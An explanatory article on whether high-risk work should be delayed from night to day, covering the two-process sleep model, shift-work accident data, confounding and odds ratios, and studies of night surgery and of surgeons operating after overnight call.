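# Scheduling high-risk operations for the hours when people are most alert

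## Why the hour of an operation can matter

People can choose when to carry out some operations that are dangerous and hard to undo. A surgeon can operate at 2 a.m. or wait until 8. A telephone company can load a new configuration onto its routers tonight or tomorrow afternoon. Transplant units and power stations also choose between going ahead at night with whoever is on duty and waiting until morning. More recently, the same choice has arisen for people who approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks by running commands.

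Tired people make mistakes, which is the usual argument for waiting until daytime. Night also changes things other than tiredness, and many people at work at noon are not rested. A rested person has slept enough, has been awake long enough to shake off sleep, and is working outside the hours when their own body clock makes them least alert.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Two processes largely determine how sleepy a person is. Sleep pressure, the drive to sleep, grows with every hour awake and falls during sleep. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, regardless of how long the person has been awake. The sleep researcher Alexander Borbély combined the two in a model around 1980, and he describes how he developed it in *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022).

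He called sleep pressure Process S and measured it through slow-wave activity, the large, slow brain waves of deep sleep. In the main human experiment, volunteers slept normally, stayed awake for 40.5 hours, and then slept for two recovery nights. Slow waves started at a higher level after the long vigil, and during both normal and recovery sleep they declined exponentially at the same rate. The model therefore has S falling exponentially in sleep and rising in waking towards a ceiling:

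asleep: S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/a)

awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/b)

S₀ is the level of S at the start of the period, t is the number of hours since then, and a and b are constants that set how fast S changes. The falling curve came from data, but the rising one was at first an assumption. Process C, the clock, is a wave that repeats every day, and total sleepiness is the sum of S and C.

Sleep pressure and the internal clock do seem to be separate. Animals whose internal clock Borbély's group had destroyed still slept more deeply after sleep deprivation. Adding the two together is only an approximation, though. Borbély notes that the daily rhythm of waking vanishes when sleep pressure is high, which a plain sum would not predict. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews forty years of experiments and reports findings for and against the model.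 The model holds up well enough as a way of thinking about who is fit to do what at which hour.

People who sleep at night are least alert between roughly 2 and 6 a.m., a period called the circadian low. Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2026), in *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness*, put its deepest point at about 3 to 5 a.m. Many people also notice a smaller dip in the early afternoon. The low comes later for people who naturally sleep later. If it is deepest between 3 and 5 a.m. for someone who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., it would be deepest three hours later, between 6 and 8 a.m., for someone who naturally sleeps from 2 to 10 a.m. By then, staff at a hospital or office may assume that the risky hours are over.

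Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, also temporarily impairs reaction time, memory and decision-making. It typically clears in 15 to 30 minutes, according to the review *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, though some studies found people still improving two hours after getting up. Waking in the circadian low, waking from deep sleep and having slept too little beforehand all make it worse, according to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*. Someone woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. can easily meet all three conditions.

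### Three people on one night

The table follows three people from noon to noon. The engineer sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and is on call at home. The night worker has a permanent night job and sleeps from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. The surgeon got up at 7 a.m., is on call in the hospital and never gets to bed. S runs from 0 to 1. The values of a (4 hours) and b (18 hours) are round numbers assumed for illustration.

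| Clock time | Engineer | Night worker | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | awake 5 h, S = 0.31 | asleep 3 h, S = 0.31 | awake 5 h, S = 0.31 |
| 11 p.m. | goes to bed, S = 0.62 | awake 7 h, S = 0.40 | awake 16 h, S = 0.62 |
| 3 a.m. | phone rings, S = 0.23 | awake 11 h, S = 0.52 | awake 20 h, S = 0.70 |
| 7 a.m. | awake 4 h, S = 0.38 | awake 15 h, S = 0.61 | awake 24 h, S = 0.76 |
| Noon | awake 9 h, S = 0.53 | asleep 3 h, S = 0.31 | awake 29 h, S = 0.82 |

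An engineer woken by a call at 3 a.m. after four hours of sleep has less sleep pressure than at noon the day before, because sleep has relieved most of it. The impairment comes from the body clock, which is at its low point for alertness, and from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Half an hour in a bright room will help with the sleep inertia but will not change the effect of the body clock.

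The night worker has been up for eleven hours and has no sleep inertia, but this worker's body clock is probably still not well adjusted to night work. Folkard (2008), in *Do permanent night workers show circadian adjustment?*, reviewed six studies that tracked the clock through melatonin, a hormone that the body releases at night. Fewer than 3% of permanent night workers had fully adjusted, and fewer than one in four had adjusted enough to benefit. This is because most night workers go back to sleeping at night on their days off, and bright morning light on the way home shifts the clock back towards day hours, as *Circadian rhythms of European and African-Americans after a large delay of sleep* explains. In *Circadian Adaptation to Night Shift Work Influences Sleep, Performance, Mood*, 7 of 17 police officers had almost exactly reversed their daily rhythm after seven nights in a row, while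 the rhythm of the other ten had barely moved. The officers who adapted had seen more light at night.

*Sleep duration and quality in permanent night work*, the one direct comparison to hand, followed 90 warehouse workers and found no difference in sleep between morning and evening types, although late risers might be expected to cope better with night work. All of the workers had chosen permanent nights, however, so people of either type who could not stand it had probably left already.

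The surgeon at noon is in the opposite position to the engineer. The surgeon's body clock favours alertness and there is no sleep inertia, but sleep pressure is far above its normal bedtime level. *The importance of extended working hours for work-related injuries* (Garde, 2021) cites the finding that 18 hours awake impairs performance about as much as a blood alcohol content of 0.05%. The surgeon had been awake that long by 1 a.m. and is still working eleven hours later, during normal working hours.

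### Accident rates by shift

Showing that more goes wrong at night requires accident records. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, concluded from such records that both safety and output may suffer on night shifts. Folkard and Lombardi (2004), in *Toward a "Risk Index" to Assess Work Schedules*, pooled eight sets of data from five studies in which the underlying danger appeared to be the same on every shift. Accidents and injuries were 18% more frequent on afternoon shifts (starting between 1 and 4 p.m.) and 30% more frequent on night shifts (starting between 9 p.m. and midnight) than on morning shifts (starting between 5 and 8 a.m.).

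A 30% difference is real but not huge, and other features of a schedule matter about as much. In the same work, risk was 36% higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. A 12-hour shift carried an estimated 27% more risk than an 8-hour shift. In the one plant where anyone had measured the effect of breaks, risk doubled over the two hours between breaks. Combining such figures, Folkard and Lombardi estimated that two 12-hour nights are about as risky, per shift, as six 8-hour nights.

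The accident figures also fit poorly with how sleepy people feel. Vieten and colleagues pooled 48 studies in which workers rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Workers were sleepiest on night shifts, averaging 5.2 against 4.2 on day shifts. They were least sleepy on afternoon shifts, even though these include part of the afternoon dip and had 18% more accidents than morning shifts in the older data. Workers were also sleepier on the first night of a run than on later nights, whereas accidents increase from night to night. Vieten and colleagues suggest that workers may make up for sleepiness with extra effort, and that a sleepiness scale may miss other kinds of fatigue. In either case, asking workers how sleepy they feel during a night shift is a weak safety check.

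A more basic difficulty with comparing shifts is that the work differs. Factories often save long production runs, which need less intervention and so are safer, for the night, and the number of workers and supervisors changes too. A raw count of accidents by shift doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the hour, so an analyst can wrongly credit the hour with both. This error is called confounding. It can make the night look safer than it is, as in the factory, or more dangerous, as when hospitals operate at night mainly on patients who are too sick to wait.

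The Danish study *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* (Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues, 2026) used payroll and hospital records for 192,711 hospital employees. Permanent day workers had 93 injuries per thousand person-years and permanent night workers had 105, a ratio of 0.88. The two groups also did different jobs. Nurses and assistant nurses made up 89% of the permanent night group and 28% of the permanent day group, which was mostly administrative and service staff. Once the researchers adjusted for job type, age and sex, the ratio was 0.99, or no difference. Employees who rotated through day, evening and night shifts still had 1.37 times the injury rate of permanent night workers.

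Even after the adjustment, the study is better evidence about schedules than about hours of the day. The researchers had no record of which tasks people did on each shift, and they counted injuries at home as well as at work. People who sleep badly by day also tend to quit permanent nights, so those who remain are better able to tolerate the schedule.

Researchers can get round differences between people by comparing each person with himself or herself. Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, did this for hospital staff in Finland, comparing the shifts on which people were injured with other shifts the same people had worked. They reported the result as an odds ratio, as do most of the medical studies in later sections. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If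 3 patients in 100 die after night operations and 2 in 100 after day operations, the odds are 3/97 and 2/98, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For rare events the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, which is 1.5 in this case, but for common events it is further from 1. If the risks were 60 in 100 and 40 in 100, the ratio of risks would still be 1.5, but the odds ratio would be 2.25.

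In the Finnish data, the odds ratio for injury on a night shift was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.08), which shows no excess. On a shift that followed a night shift, it was 1.33 (1.17 to 1.52). Comparing people with themselves removes differences in age or temperament, but not differences in the work. Staff on a ward at night have fewer patients to lift and move, so the 0.98 may hide some effect of tiredness. The 1.33 is harder to explain away, and it suggests more reason to worry about a surgeon operating at noon after a night shift than about an engineer working at 3 a.m.

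### What "night" bundles together

At least three things change at night, and each calls for a different response. People are more tired, for the reasons above. There are also fewer of them, and they are often less senior. The specialist is at home, the colleague who would help is covering another ward, and nobody is at the next desk to notice a mistyped command. The work is also different, because the tasks organisations do at night tend to be those that cannot wait or those they have deliberately scheduled for then.

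If tiredness causes bad results at night, moving an operation to the morning helps only if the morning team has slept, and a well-run night roster might help just as much. If thin staffing is the cause, the morning helps even when the individuals are no fresher, but so would a second expert on duty at night. If the cause is the work itself, moving the operation doesn't help. A ruptured artery is just as dangerous at 10 a.m., and waiting will have made the patient worse. Studies of deaths after night surgery have to separate these three causes to show what effect the hour had.

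The effects of tiredness and thin staffing can also multiply. A serious error gets through when someone makes it and nobody catches it. Suppose that at night the person doing the work is 30% more likely to make an error, and the person checking is 30% more likely to miss it. The chance of an error getting through is then 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times the daytime figure. With no checker, it could be many times higher. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 30% in the accident data, most of which concerns minor injuries on the shop floor.

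### When waiting is worth it

A simple comparison puts these pieces together. Let p be the chance that a serious error gets through and L the harm it then does, including the harm that builds up while people notice and repair it. The expected loss is p × L. Waiting has a cost of its own, such as a worsening illness or a fault that stays unpatched. Holding a night-time operation until day makes sense only if

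p(night) × L(night) > p(day) × L(day) + cost of delay

The case for delaying a night operation until daytime depends at least as much on how bad the worst outcome is as on how tired people are. If an operation has a 1% chance of serious error by day and 1.3% at night, and an error costs $1 million at either hour, the expected loss is $10,000 by day and $13,000 at night. Waiting is then worth at most $3,000, and the operation should go ahead at night if the delay costs more. If an error would cost $100 million, waiting is worth up to $300,000.

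L can also be smaller at night, because fewer people are exposed. If a network failure at 3 a.m. hits a fifth as many customers as one at 3 p.m., the expected loss at night in the first example falls to $2,600, compared with $10,000 during the day, even though errors are more likely. With p 30% higher at night, night is the better choice whenever L(night) is below about 77% of L(day), even before counting the cost of delay. This is the reason for the maintenance window, an agreed period, usually at night, when engineers may change a live system.

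Working at night, when fewer people are using the system, reduces the harm from a fault only if repair is quick. If the harm per hour is a fifth as large but the fault takes five times as long to find and fix, because the people who understand the system are asleep, the total harm is the same. If the outage continues into the working day, the total is larger. And when the damage is permanent, as when a database with no backup is lost, the number of people using the system at that moment may matter very little.

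For a patient on an operating table, L hardly shrinks at night either, and it may grow if nobody is nearby to deal with a complication. Most of the argument in medicine is therefore about p and the harm caused by delay. The p on the right-hand side should be that of whoever will do the work in the morning. If the surgeon in the table puts off a 3 a.m. operation until noon and then does it without having slept, S will have risen from 0.70 to 0.82. In exchange, the patient gets a better hour on the surgeon's body clock and a hospital with more staff on hand.

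## Surgery at night and the risk of death

Patients die more often after surgery at night than after surgery by day. A systematic review from 2020 pooled 40 observational studies, in which researchers did not decide when patients had surgery, with 2,957,065 adults in total. Deaths were counted if they occurred in hospital or within 30 days. Across the 38 studies with unadjusted figures, the odds ratio for death after night or after-hours surgery was 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.83). Across the 18 with figures adjusted for differences between patients, it was 1.16 (1.06 to 1.28).

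To adjust, researchers fit a statistical model that estimates each patient's risk from facts such as age, illness and type of operation, and then see how much the hour adds. The usual measure of illness is the ASA class, which the anaesthetist assigns before surgery. It runs from 1 for a healthy person to 5 for someone who will probably die without the operation. The model can only adjust for recorded differences. The drop from 1.47 to 1.16 suggests that about two-thirds of the raw excess comes from who has surgery at night, but this is a rough estimate because the 18 adjusted studies are not the same set as the 38 unadjusted ones.

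If 2% of patients die after daytime surgery, an odds ratio of 1.16 means that about 2.3% die after surgery at night, or three more deaths per thousand operations. Even if the time of day causes all of these extra deaths, waiting until morning saves lives only if the delay causes fewer than three deaths per thousand patients.

The reviewers rated the certainty of their evidence as low. They judged 12 of the 40 studies to be of poor quality because the day and night patients were too different to compare. The results also varied widely. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies is not due to chance, was 97% for the unadjusted figures and 67% for the adjusted ones. The figure of 1.16 is therefore an average over hospitals and operations where the effect of the hour may be much larger or absent. The reviewers thought that differences in patients and procedures did not completely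 explain the excess risk. But the studies varied too much for them to analyse urgent operations separately, which is the comparison a surgeon deciding whether to wait would most want.

### Transfusions and handovers

Althoff, Wachtendorf and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of night surgery on postoperative mortality and morbidity*, investigated why more patients die after night surgery. They used the records of more than 300,000 patients who had non-cardiac surgery at two hospital networks. They defined night surgery as an operation with the first incision between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., which applied to 8% of patients. According to *Night-Time Surgery* (2020), a hospital safety column from Patient Safety Solutions, 3.4% of night patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.9% of day patients. Those raw figures give an odds ratio of about 3.9, which fell to 1.26 after adjustment.

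The excess was larger among non-emergency patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.35, and was not statistically significant among emergency patients. If the whole excess came from night patients being sicker, one would expect it to be clearest among the emergencies. But non-emergency patients who reach the operating theatre after 5 p.m. are still an unusual group. Some are there because an earlier operation overran, and others because the surgeon has a full list the next morning and would rather finish that night, which Patient Safety Solutions considers one of the main reasons hospitals don't postpone such operations.

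Studies of elective surgery, where the patient could have waited, have had conflicting results. The systematic review *Effect of time of day on outcomes in elective surgery* includes three studies, with 611,230 patients, in which mortality was higher after evening or night operations (odds ratios from 1.35 to 3.98). Three other studies, with 142,355 patients, showed no difference.

Althoff's group then looked at blood transfusions and anaesthetist handovers, which are both more common at night and which a hospital could change. Night patients received transfusions during surgery about twice as often as day patients (5.5% against 2.8%). Part of the gap remained after the researchers allowed for blood loss and anaemia, which suggests that doctors gave blood more readily at night to similar patients. One anaesthetist took over from another during 22.6% of night operations and 8.8% of day operations.

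A mediation analysis estimates how much of an association would disappear if an intermediate step were the same in both groups. Transfusions accounted for about 5% of the effect of night surgery on deaths and complications, and handovers for about 4% of its effect on complications. Equal transfusion rates would lower the odds ratio for death from 1.26 to about 1.25, and equal handover rates would lower the odds ratio for complications from 1.41 to about 1.39. If night surgery does raise the risk, most of the increase in these data has some other cause.

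Even the small share attributed to handovers is doubtful. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, a review of 13 cohort studies and one randomised trial, found a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications in operations with a handover, but its authors warn against concluding that the handover was the cause. Long operations have more handovers and are also more dangerous. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, found no link in 12,111 operations at two hospitals, and they list the time of day among the factors that could explain the link other researchers had found. In heart surgery, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* found that handovers were associated with higher mortality only when the operation had started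 in regular working hours, the opposite of what would be expected if handovers made night surgery more dangerous.

A handover also replaces a tired anaesthetist with a fresher one who knows the patient less well. If a hospital banned handovers at night to protect continuity, staff would work longer, and their tiredness could easily cancel out the benefit of knowing the patient better.

### The peak at 4 a.m.

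In one large European dataset, the death rate peaked at the bottom of the circadian low. *Nonelective surgery at night and in-hospital mortality* (van Zaane, van Klei and colleagues, 2015) used a survey of one week's surgery in April 2011 at 498 hospitals in 28 countries. Of the 11,290 urgent or emergency patients analysed, 636 died in hospital. Among those whose anaesthesia began between 4 and 5 a.m., 19.1% died, and the unadjusted odds ratio for that hour was 6.37 (2.72 to 14.95).

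An effect of that size would be much larger than the 30% increase in accidents on night shifts. Selection explains it better, because a patient who reaches hospital at 4 a.m. and can safely wait four hours usually will, so those operated on at that hour are mostly people who can't wait. Patients who had surgery between midnight and 8 a.m. were on average six years younger than the daytime patients, but the proportion in ASA class 5 was five times as high (2.5% against 0.5%), and the proportion who went on to intensive care was about twice as high. There were also only 725 night patients, spread over eight hours, so a few more or fewer deaths could greatly change the figure for a single hour.

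After van Zaane's group adjusted for age, ASA class, urgency, the severity of the operation and cirrhosis, the differences between individual hours were no longer significant. For the night as a whole, the odds ratio fell from 1.62 to 1.20 (0.90 to 1.60). They concluded that emergency surgery in sick patients need not wait for daytime, because the risk depends on the patient's condition and the operation rather than the hour.

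The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Their estimate of 1.20 is slightly higher than the pooled estimate of 1.16, and the confidence interval runs from a small benefit to a 60% increase in the odds of death. They acknowledge that they could have missed a 20% rise in mortality, which would have taken about 17,500 patients to detect. Their result fell just short of statistical significance, which is different from showing no effect, so it doesn't contradict the pooled review.

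They also warn that the adjustment could hide a real effect of the hour. If doctors expect night surgery to be dangerous, they may grade the same patient as sicker at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. The model would then attribute some of the extra deaths to illness that wasn't there.

### Hip fractures

In Norway, by contrast, the raw death rate after hip fracture surgery was lowest for operations at night. Boutera, Dybvik and colleagues (2026), in *After-hours hip fracture surgery*, analysed 98,607 patients aged 65 or over who had hip fracture operations between 2005 and 2023. Of those who had surgery at night (10 p.m. to 8 a.m.), 7.8% died within 30 days, compared with 9.2% for the evening (4 to 10 p.m.) and 9.6% for the day. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for night against day was 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98), meaning that night patients died at a rate about 9% lower than day patients.

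An operation is unlikely to become safer because it takes place at night, and Boutera's group do not claim that it does. A broken hip usually needs surgery within a day or two, so hospitals have some choice about who goes first. An 84-year-old with severe heart disease may wait until morning, when the hospital is fully resourced to deal with complications, while a fitter patient with a simple fracture can have surgery at 11 p.m. In the register, 10% of day patients were in the two worst ASA classes, compared with 5.7% of night patients. Undisplaced fractures of the femoral neck, in which the broken ends are still in line, made up 20% of night cases and 11% of day cases. About a third of night patients had surgery within 12 hours, compared with 8% of day patients.

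The model adjusted for all these differences, but only as coarsely as the register records them. ASA class 3 covers well over half of the patients, and their health varies widely. Within the worst classes, night patients had an even lower death rate relative to day patients (hazard ratio 0.82), as one would expect if surgeons were picking the stronger patients within each class as well as between classes.

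The word "night" is misleading here too, because 65% of the 11,036 night operations began between 10 p.m. and midnight. Only about 3,900 of the 98,607 patients, or 4%, had operations that started between midnight and 8 a.m. A surgeon who starts at 10.30 p.m. may have been awake for more than 15 hours but is not yet in the circadian low. The register therefore has much more data on operations that began in the late evening than on those that began after midnight.

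The same selection can make night surgery look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Within a year, 6.0% of night patients needed another operation, compared with 4.9% of day patients. But surgeons at night more often fixed the bone with screws and less often replaced part of the joint, partly because night surgery was more common in the early years of the register, when screws were the usual method. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for reoperation was 1.01. In these patients, the raw data showed fewer deaths but more reoperations after night surgery, and much or all of each difference came from the choice of patient and procedure.

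The difference in surgeons' experience between day and night is harder to attribute to selection. Where the register recorded experience, surgeons with less than three years of it performed 25% of night operations and 11% of day operations. Surgeons nevertheless reported complications during surgery in 2.9% of cases at every time of day. This is weak evidence that inexperience did no harm, because surgeons were reporting on themselves and the night cases were simpler. The equal rates do suggest that hospitals were matching easier cases to the staff available.

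A much smaller hip study had a very different result. *A Case-Control Study of Hip Fracture Surgery Timing and Mortality* (Ramji, Trudeau and colleagues, 2021) covered 170 patients at one American teaching hospital. Nine of the 49 patients whose surgery began between 4 p.m. and 7 a.m. died within 90 days, compared with three of the 121 who had surgery during the day. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 8.91 (confidence interval 2.19 to 33.22).

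With 12 deaths, adjustment can do very little. A common rule of thumb, which van Zaane's group also cite, allows one variable in the model for every ten deaths. Ramji's group tested more than twenty characteristics and kept five. In so small a sample, even quite large differences between patients may not be statistically significant. Ramji's group reported no significant differences in other illnesses, yet atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, affected 41% of the night patients and 26% of the day patients. Three of the four night patients who died before leaving hospital had heart disease.

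"Night" in Ramji's study also began at 4 p.m., and the hospital made more theatre time available for hip fractures from 4.30 p.m. The nearest equivalent in Norway is the evening group of 40,916 patients, who had a hazard ratio for death of 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04). An eightfold effect of the hour is very hard to reconcile with that result. Operations at Ramji's hospital took as long at night as by day, and patients lost about as much blood, so even if the night patients did fare worse because of the hour, the cause may have been their care afterwards. The paper also quotes the pooled odds ratio of 1.47 as the adjusted figure, which triples the excess that the pooled studies support.

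### Gallbladder surgery as a worked example

Matching deals with confounding more transparently than a statistical model does, because readers can see which patients are being compared. In *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors*, Merati-Kashani, Canal and colleagues (2021) used matching on 11,459 gallbladder removals from a Swiss quality database. Complications occurred in 12% of patients operated on at night (7 p.m. to 6 a.m.) and 6.1% of those operated on during the day.

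Emergency admissions made up 85% of the night group and 34% of the day group. Gallstones with acute inflammation were about twice as common at night, and more of the night patients had other illnesses. So the researchers looked for a day patient to match each night patient on age, sex, ASA class, diagnosis, insurance, type of admission, type of operation, the surgeon's seniority and whether the patient had another illness. They found 274 pairs.

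| Group | Complications by day | Complications at night |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 645 of 10,495 (6.1%) | 118 of 964 (12%) |
| Matched patients | 23 of 274 (8.4%) | 27 of 274 (9.9%) |
| Night patients with no match | | 91 of 690 (13%) |

From the first row to the second, the daytime rate rises because the day patients who resemble night patients are sicker than the average day patient. The night-time rate falls because the night patients who resemble day patients are healthier than the average night patient. The gap shrinks from about six percentage points to one and a half, so acute gallbladder disease explains most of the apparent danger of operating at night. Before matching, 0.56% of day patients and 0.52% of night patients died, though the night figure rests on five deaths.

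The title of the paper goes further than this. The last row of the table, calculated by subtracting the matched night patients from all night patients, contains 690 people for whom the researchers found no comparable day patient. They make up 72% of the night group and had the highest rate of complications, but the matched comparison can't show whether a daytime operation would have been better for them. For the 274 with a match, the odds ratio works out at about 1.19, with a confidence interval of very roughly 0.7 to 2.1. When Merati-Kashani's group instead applied a statistical model to all 11,459 patients, the odds ratio for complications at night was 1.35 (1.04 to 1.74), which is statistically significant.

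The matching may also have hidden part of the effect the researchers were looking for. In 30% of night operations, compared with 11% by day, the surgeon began with keyhole surgery and had to switch to opening the abdomen. The cause may be a more inflamed gallbladder, or a tired or less experienced surgeon who runs into difficulty. The researchers paired patients who had a switch with others who had one, so their comparison leaves out any harm that operating at night does by causing a switch. They also matched on the surgeon's seniority, which leaves out any harm from having junior staff on duty at night. This helps isolate the effect of tiredness, but a patient deciding whether to have the operation tonight needs an estimate that includes that harm, because they will get whoever is on duty.

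### Morning and afternoon

If the hour matters, there might also be a best time within the working day. *Associations of postoperative mortality with the time of day, week and year* (2018) analysed 247,475 operations of all kinds at a German university hospital. After adjustment, the odds of death were lowest for operations that started between 8 and 11 a.m. (odds ratio 0.73) and highest for those that started between 1 and 5 p.m. (1.29). Alertness dips slightly in the afternoon, but far less than at the circadian low, so the worst results would be unexpected then if alertness were the cause. The order of the operating list is a simpler explanation. Hospitals book planned operations for the morning and use gaps in the afternoon for patients who arrive or deteriorate during the day.

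Heart surgery provides a cleaner comparison, because researchers can leave out emergencies and still have tens of thousands of similar operations. In *Daytime and outcomes after cardiac surgery*, Fudulu, Dimagli and colleagues (2021) tested an idea about the patient's body clock, not the surgeon's. Surgeons often have to cut off the heart's blood supply for part of the operation. In mice, heart muscle survives this better at some times of day than at others, and an earlier study of patients had suggested that the human heart does better in the afternoon.

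Fudulu's group pooled five studies with 18,377 patients and found no clear difference in deaths between afternoon and morning surgery (odds ratio 1.10, 0.85 to 1.42). They also analysed 91,248 non-emergency operations from a British national audit. The odds ratio for death with afternoon surgery was 0.94 (0.81 to 1.09) for coronary bypass and 0.82 (0.65 to 1.03) for aortic valve replacement. In 124 patients from a separate trial, blood levels of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, also did not differ between morning and afternoon surgery.

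Even here, hospitals had scheduled different kinds of patients for the morning and afternoon. Among patients having a valve replaced, 8.1% of the morning group had previously had heart surgery, compared with 3.4% of the afternoon group, presumably because surgeons like to start the hardest cases early. The raw death rate was therefore higher in the morning, 1.7% compared with 1.3%, and those figures alone could mislead patients into preferring afternoon surgery.

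The result gives patients no reason to insist on a morning operation. It also has little bearing on surgery at 3 a.m. A surgeon who slept normally is reasonably alert at both 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the hospital has much the same staff at both times, so tiredness and thin staffing are unlikely to cause a large difference between the two.

### Start times and tiredness

None of these studies recorded how long anyone in the operating theatre had been awake. The researchers inferred fatigue from the time the operation began, but a surgeon operating at 2 a.m. may have slept all afternoon or not since the previous night. Van Zaane and colleagues point out that the start time is a reasonable stand-in for fatigue only if the evening and night teams had also worked all day, and the researchers had no data on this. Some of the studies also counted operations from 4 or 5 p.m. as night surgery, so many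 of their operations took place hours before the circadian low.

Deaths within 30 days are an imprecise measure of how tiredness affects a surgeon's work, because the patient spends an hour or two in theatre and then days on a ward, where staffing and the underlying illness also affect the result. Problems during the operation should be a better guide. *Association between nighttime surgery and occurrence of intraoperative adverse events* covers 9,861 patients, 555 of whom had surgery at night. After matching, 43.7% of night patients and 36.8% of day patients had at least one adverse event during surgery. Lung complications afterwards were not statistically significantly more common in night patients. This pattern would be expected if teams make more mistakes at night but usually recover from them, although unstable patients can also have adverse events during surgery without anyone making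 a mistake.

Swiss data on injuries suggest that deaths after night surgery have more to do with the patients' condition than with the surgeons' performance. Halvachizadeh, Teuber and colleagues (2019), in *Does the time of day in orthopedic trauma surgery affect mortality*, compared 31,692 operations and found an adjusted odds ratio for death of 1.94 (1.07 to 3.53) between midnight and 7 a.m., relative to the morning. The additional complications were mainly general ones, such as heart and lung problems. Complications of the surgery itself, which a surgeon's mistake would more directly cause, did not increase significantly. However, only 550 of the operations took place at night, and the estimate for problems during surgery was high and very uncertain (odds ratio 2.18, 0.91 to 5.18). The database did not include the severity of the injuries, and the researchers had to exclude 79% of the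 original cases because they had no recorded time of surgery.

Less experienced surgeons (residents and mid-level surgeons) also performed 79% of the operations after midnight in that study. In other places the night team is more experienced. Oulasvirta, Knuutinen and colleagues (2024), in *Night-time versus daytime surgical outcomes in chronic subdural hematomas*, studied 589 Finnish patients who needed a hole drilled in the skull to drain old blood from around the brain. Severe adverse events were less common when surgery began between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. (odds ratio 0.46, 0.23 to 0.94). Trainees often learn on this operation during the day, and the newest do not yet work nights. The operation is also short, with a median of 26 minutes, and patients usually have only a local anaesthetic. Night surgery may be riskier in neurosurgery as a whole. At the University of Michigan, according to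 Patient Safety Solutions, the adjusted odds of a complication were 53% higher for neurosurgical operations that began between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m.

The pooled excess of 16% therefore combines the effects of tiredness, of who was on duty and of unrecorded illness. The effect of tiredness alone could be larger than 16% in some operations and close to nothing in others. The pooled figure can understate it because fitter patients sometimes go to theatre at night, as in Norway, and because researchers sometimes adjust for things that tiredness itself may cause, such as a longer operation or a switch to open surgery.

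To separate these causes, researchers can compare daytime operations by surgeons who were on call the night before with daytime operations by surgeons who were not. This varies how much the surgeon has slept while keeping the hour and the hospital's staffing the same. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to surgery now or later, so that the groups don't depend on anyone's judgement about who is fit to wait.

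## Surgeons who operate the day after working at night

Many hospitals let surgeons spend a night on call and then perform planned operations the next morning. These operations help researchers study the effects of lost sleep because the time of day and staffing are the same as when the surgeon is rested. Hospitals generally book the patients before anyone knows whether the surgeon's night will be busy, so sicker patients should be no more likely to get a tired surgeon. Researchers can also compare the same kind of operation by the same surgeon after a night's work and after a night off.

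The comparison tests the effect of sleep pressure but not that of the circadian low, which has usually passed by 9 a.m. for a surgeon who normally sleeps at night. Good results the next day therefore wouldn't show that the same surgeon operates equally well at 3 a.m.

### Four large comparisons

Four studies have made this comparison for attending physicians, the North American term for fully trained doctors who are responsible for their own patients. *Risks of complications by attending physicians after performing nighttime procedures* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2009) studied 86 surgeons and 134 obstetricians and gynaecologists who had been performing a procedure at some point between midnight and 6 a.m. It matched each procedure they performed the following day with up to five of the same type by the same doctor on days without overnight work. Reviewers checked the medical records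 for complications without knowing which group a procedure belonged to.

Vinden, Nash and colleagues (2013) studied only planned keyhole gallbladder removals in Ontario. They compared each of 2,078 operations whose surgeon had operated between midnight and 7 a.m. the night before with four others by the same surgeon. The study covered 331 surgeons at 102 community hospitals, according to ECRI's *Complication Rates Similar Whether Surgeons Operate the Night Before or Not* (2013). Govindarajan and colleagues (2015), in *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work*, extended the approach to 12 kinds of planned procedure by 1,448 physicians in the same province. They counted treating any patient between midnight and 7 a.m. as night work.

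Sun and colleagues (2022) analysed 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 surgeons at 20 busy American institutions. In 2.6% of these operations, the surgeon had operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the night before. The researchers used a statistical model, rather than matched patients, to compare each surgeon's results after night work with the same surgeon's other results, adjusting for the type of operation and the patient's age and illnesses.

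| Study | Procedures after night work | Outcome | After night work | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild and colleagues | 1,876 | Complication | 5.4% | 4.9% | 1.09 (0.84 to 1.41) |
| Vinden and colleagues | 2,078 | Accidental injury by the surgeon | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.77 (0.43 to 1.37) |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | 19,489 | Death, readmission or complication | 22.2% | 22.4% | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03) |
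| Sun and colleagues | 13,098 | Death in hospital or major complication | 5.89% | 5.87% | Difference of 0.02 points (−0.47 to 0.51) |

None of the four studies found a statistically significant difference overall. The gallbladder study is the least informative, because it had only 14 injuries after night work and its confidence interval includes a 37% increase in the odds. The last two studies are much more precise. The top of the confidence interval in each corresponds to about five extra bad outcomes per thousand patients, so a large average harm is unlikely. In the larger Ontario study, 1.1% of patients in each group died within 30 days, according to The Hospitalist. Govindarajan concluded that broad changes to attending surgeons' duty hours may not be necessary.

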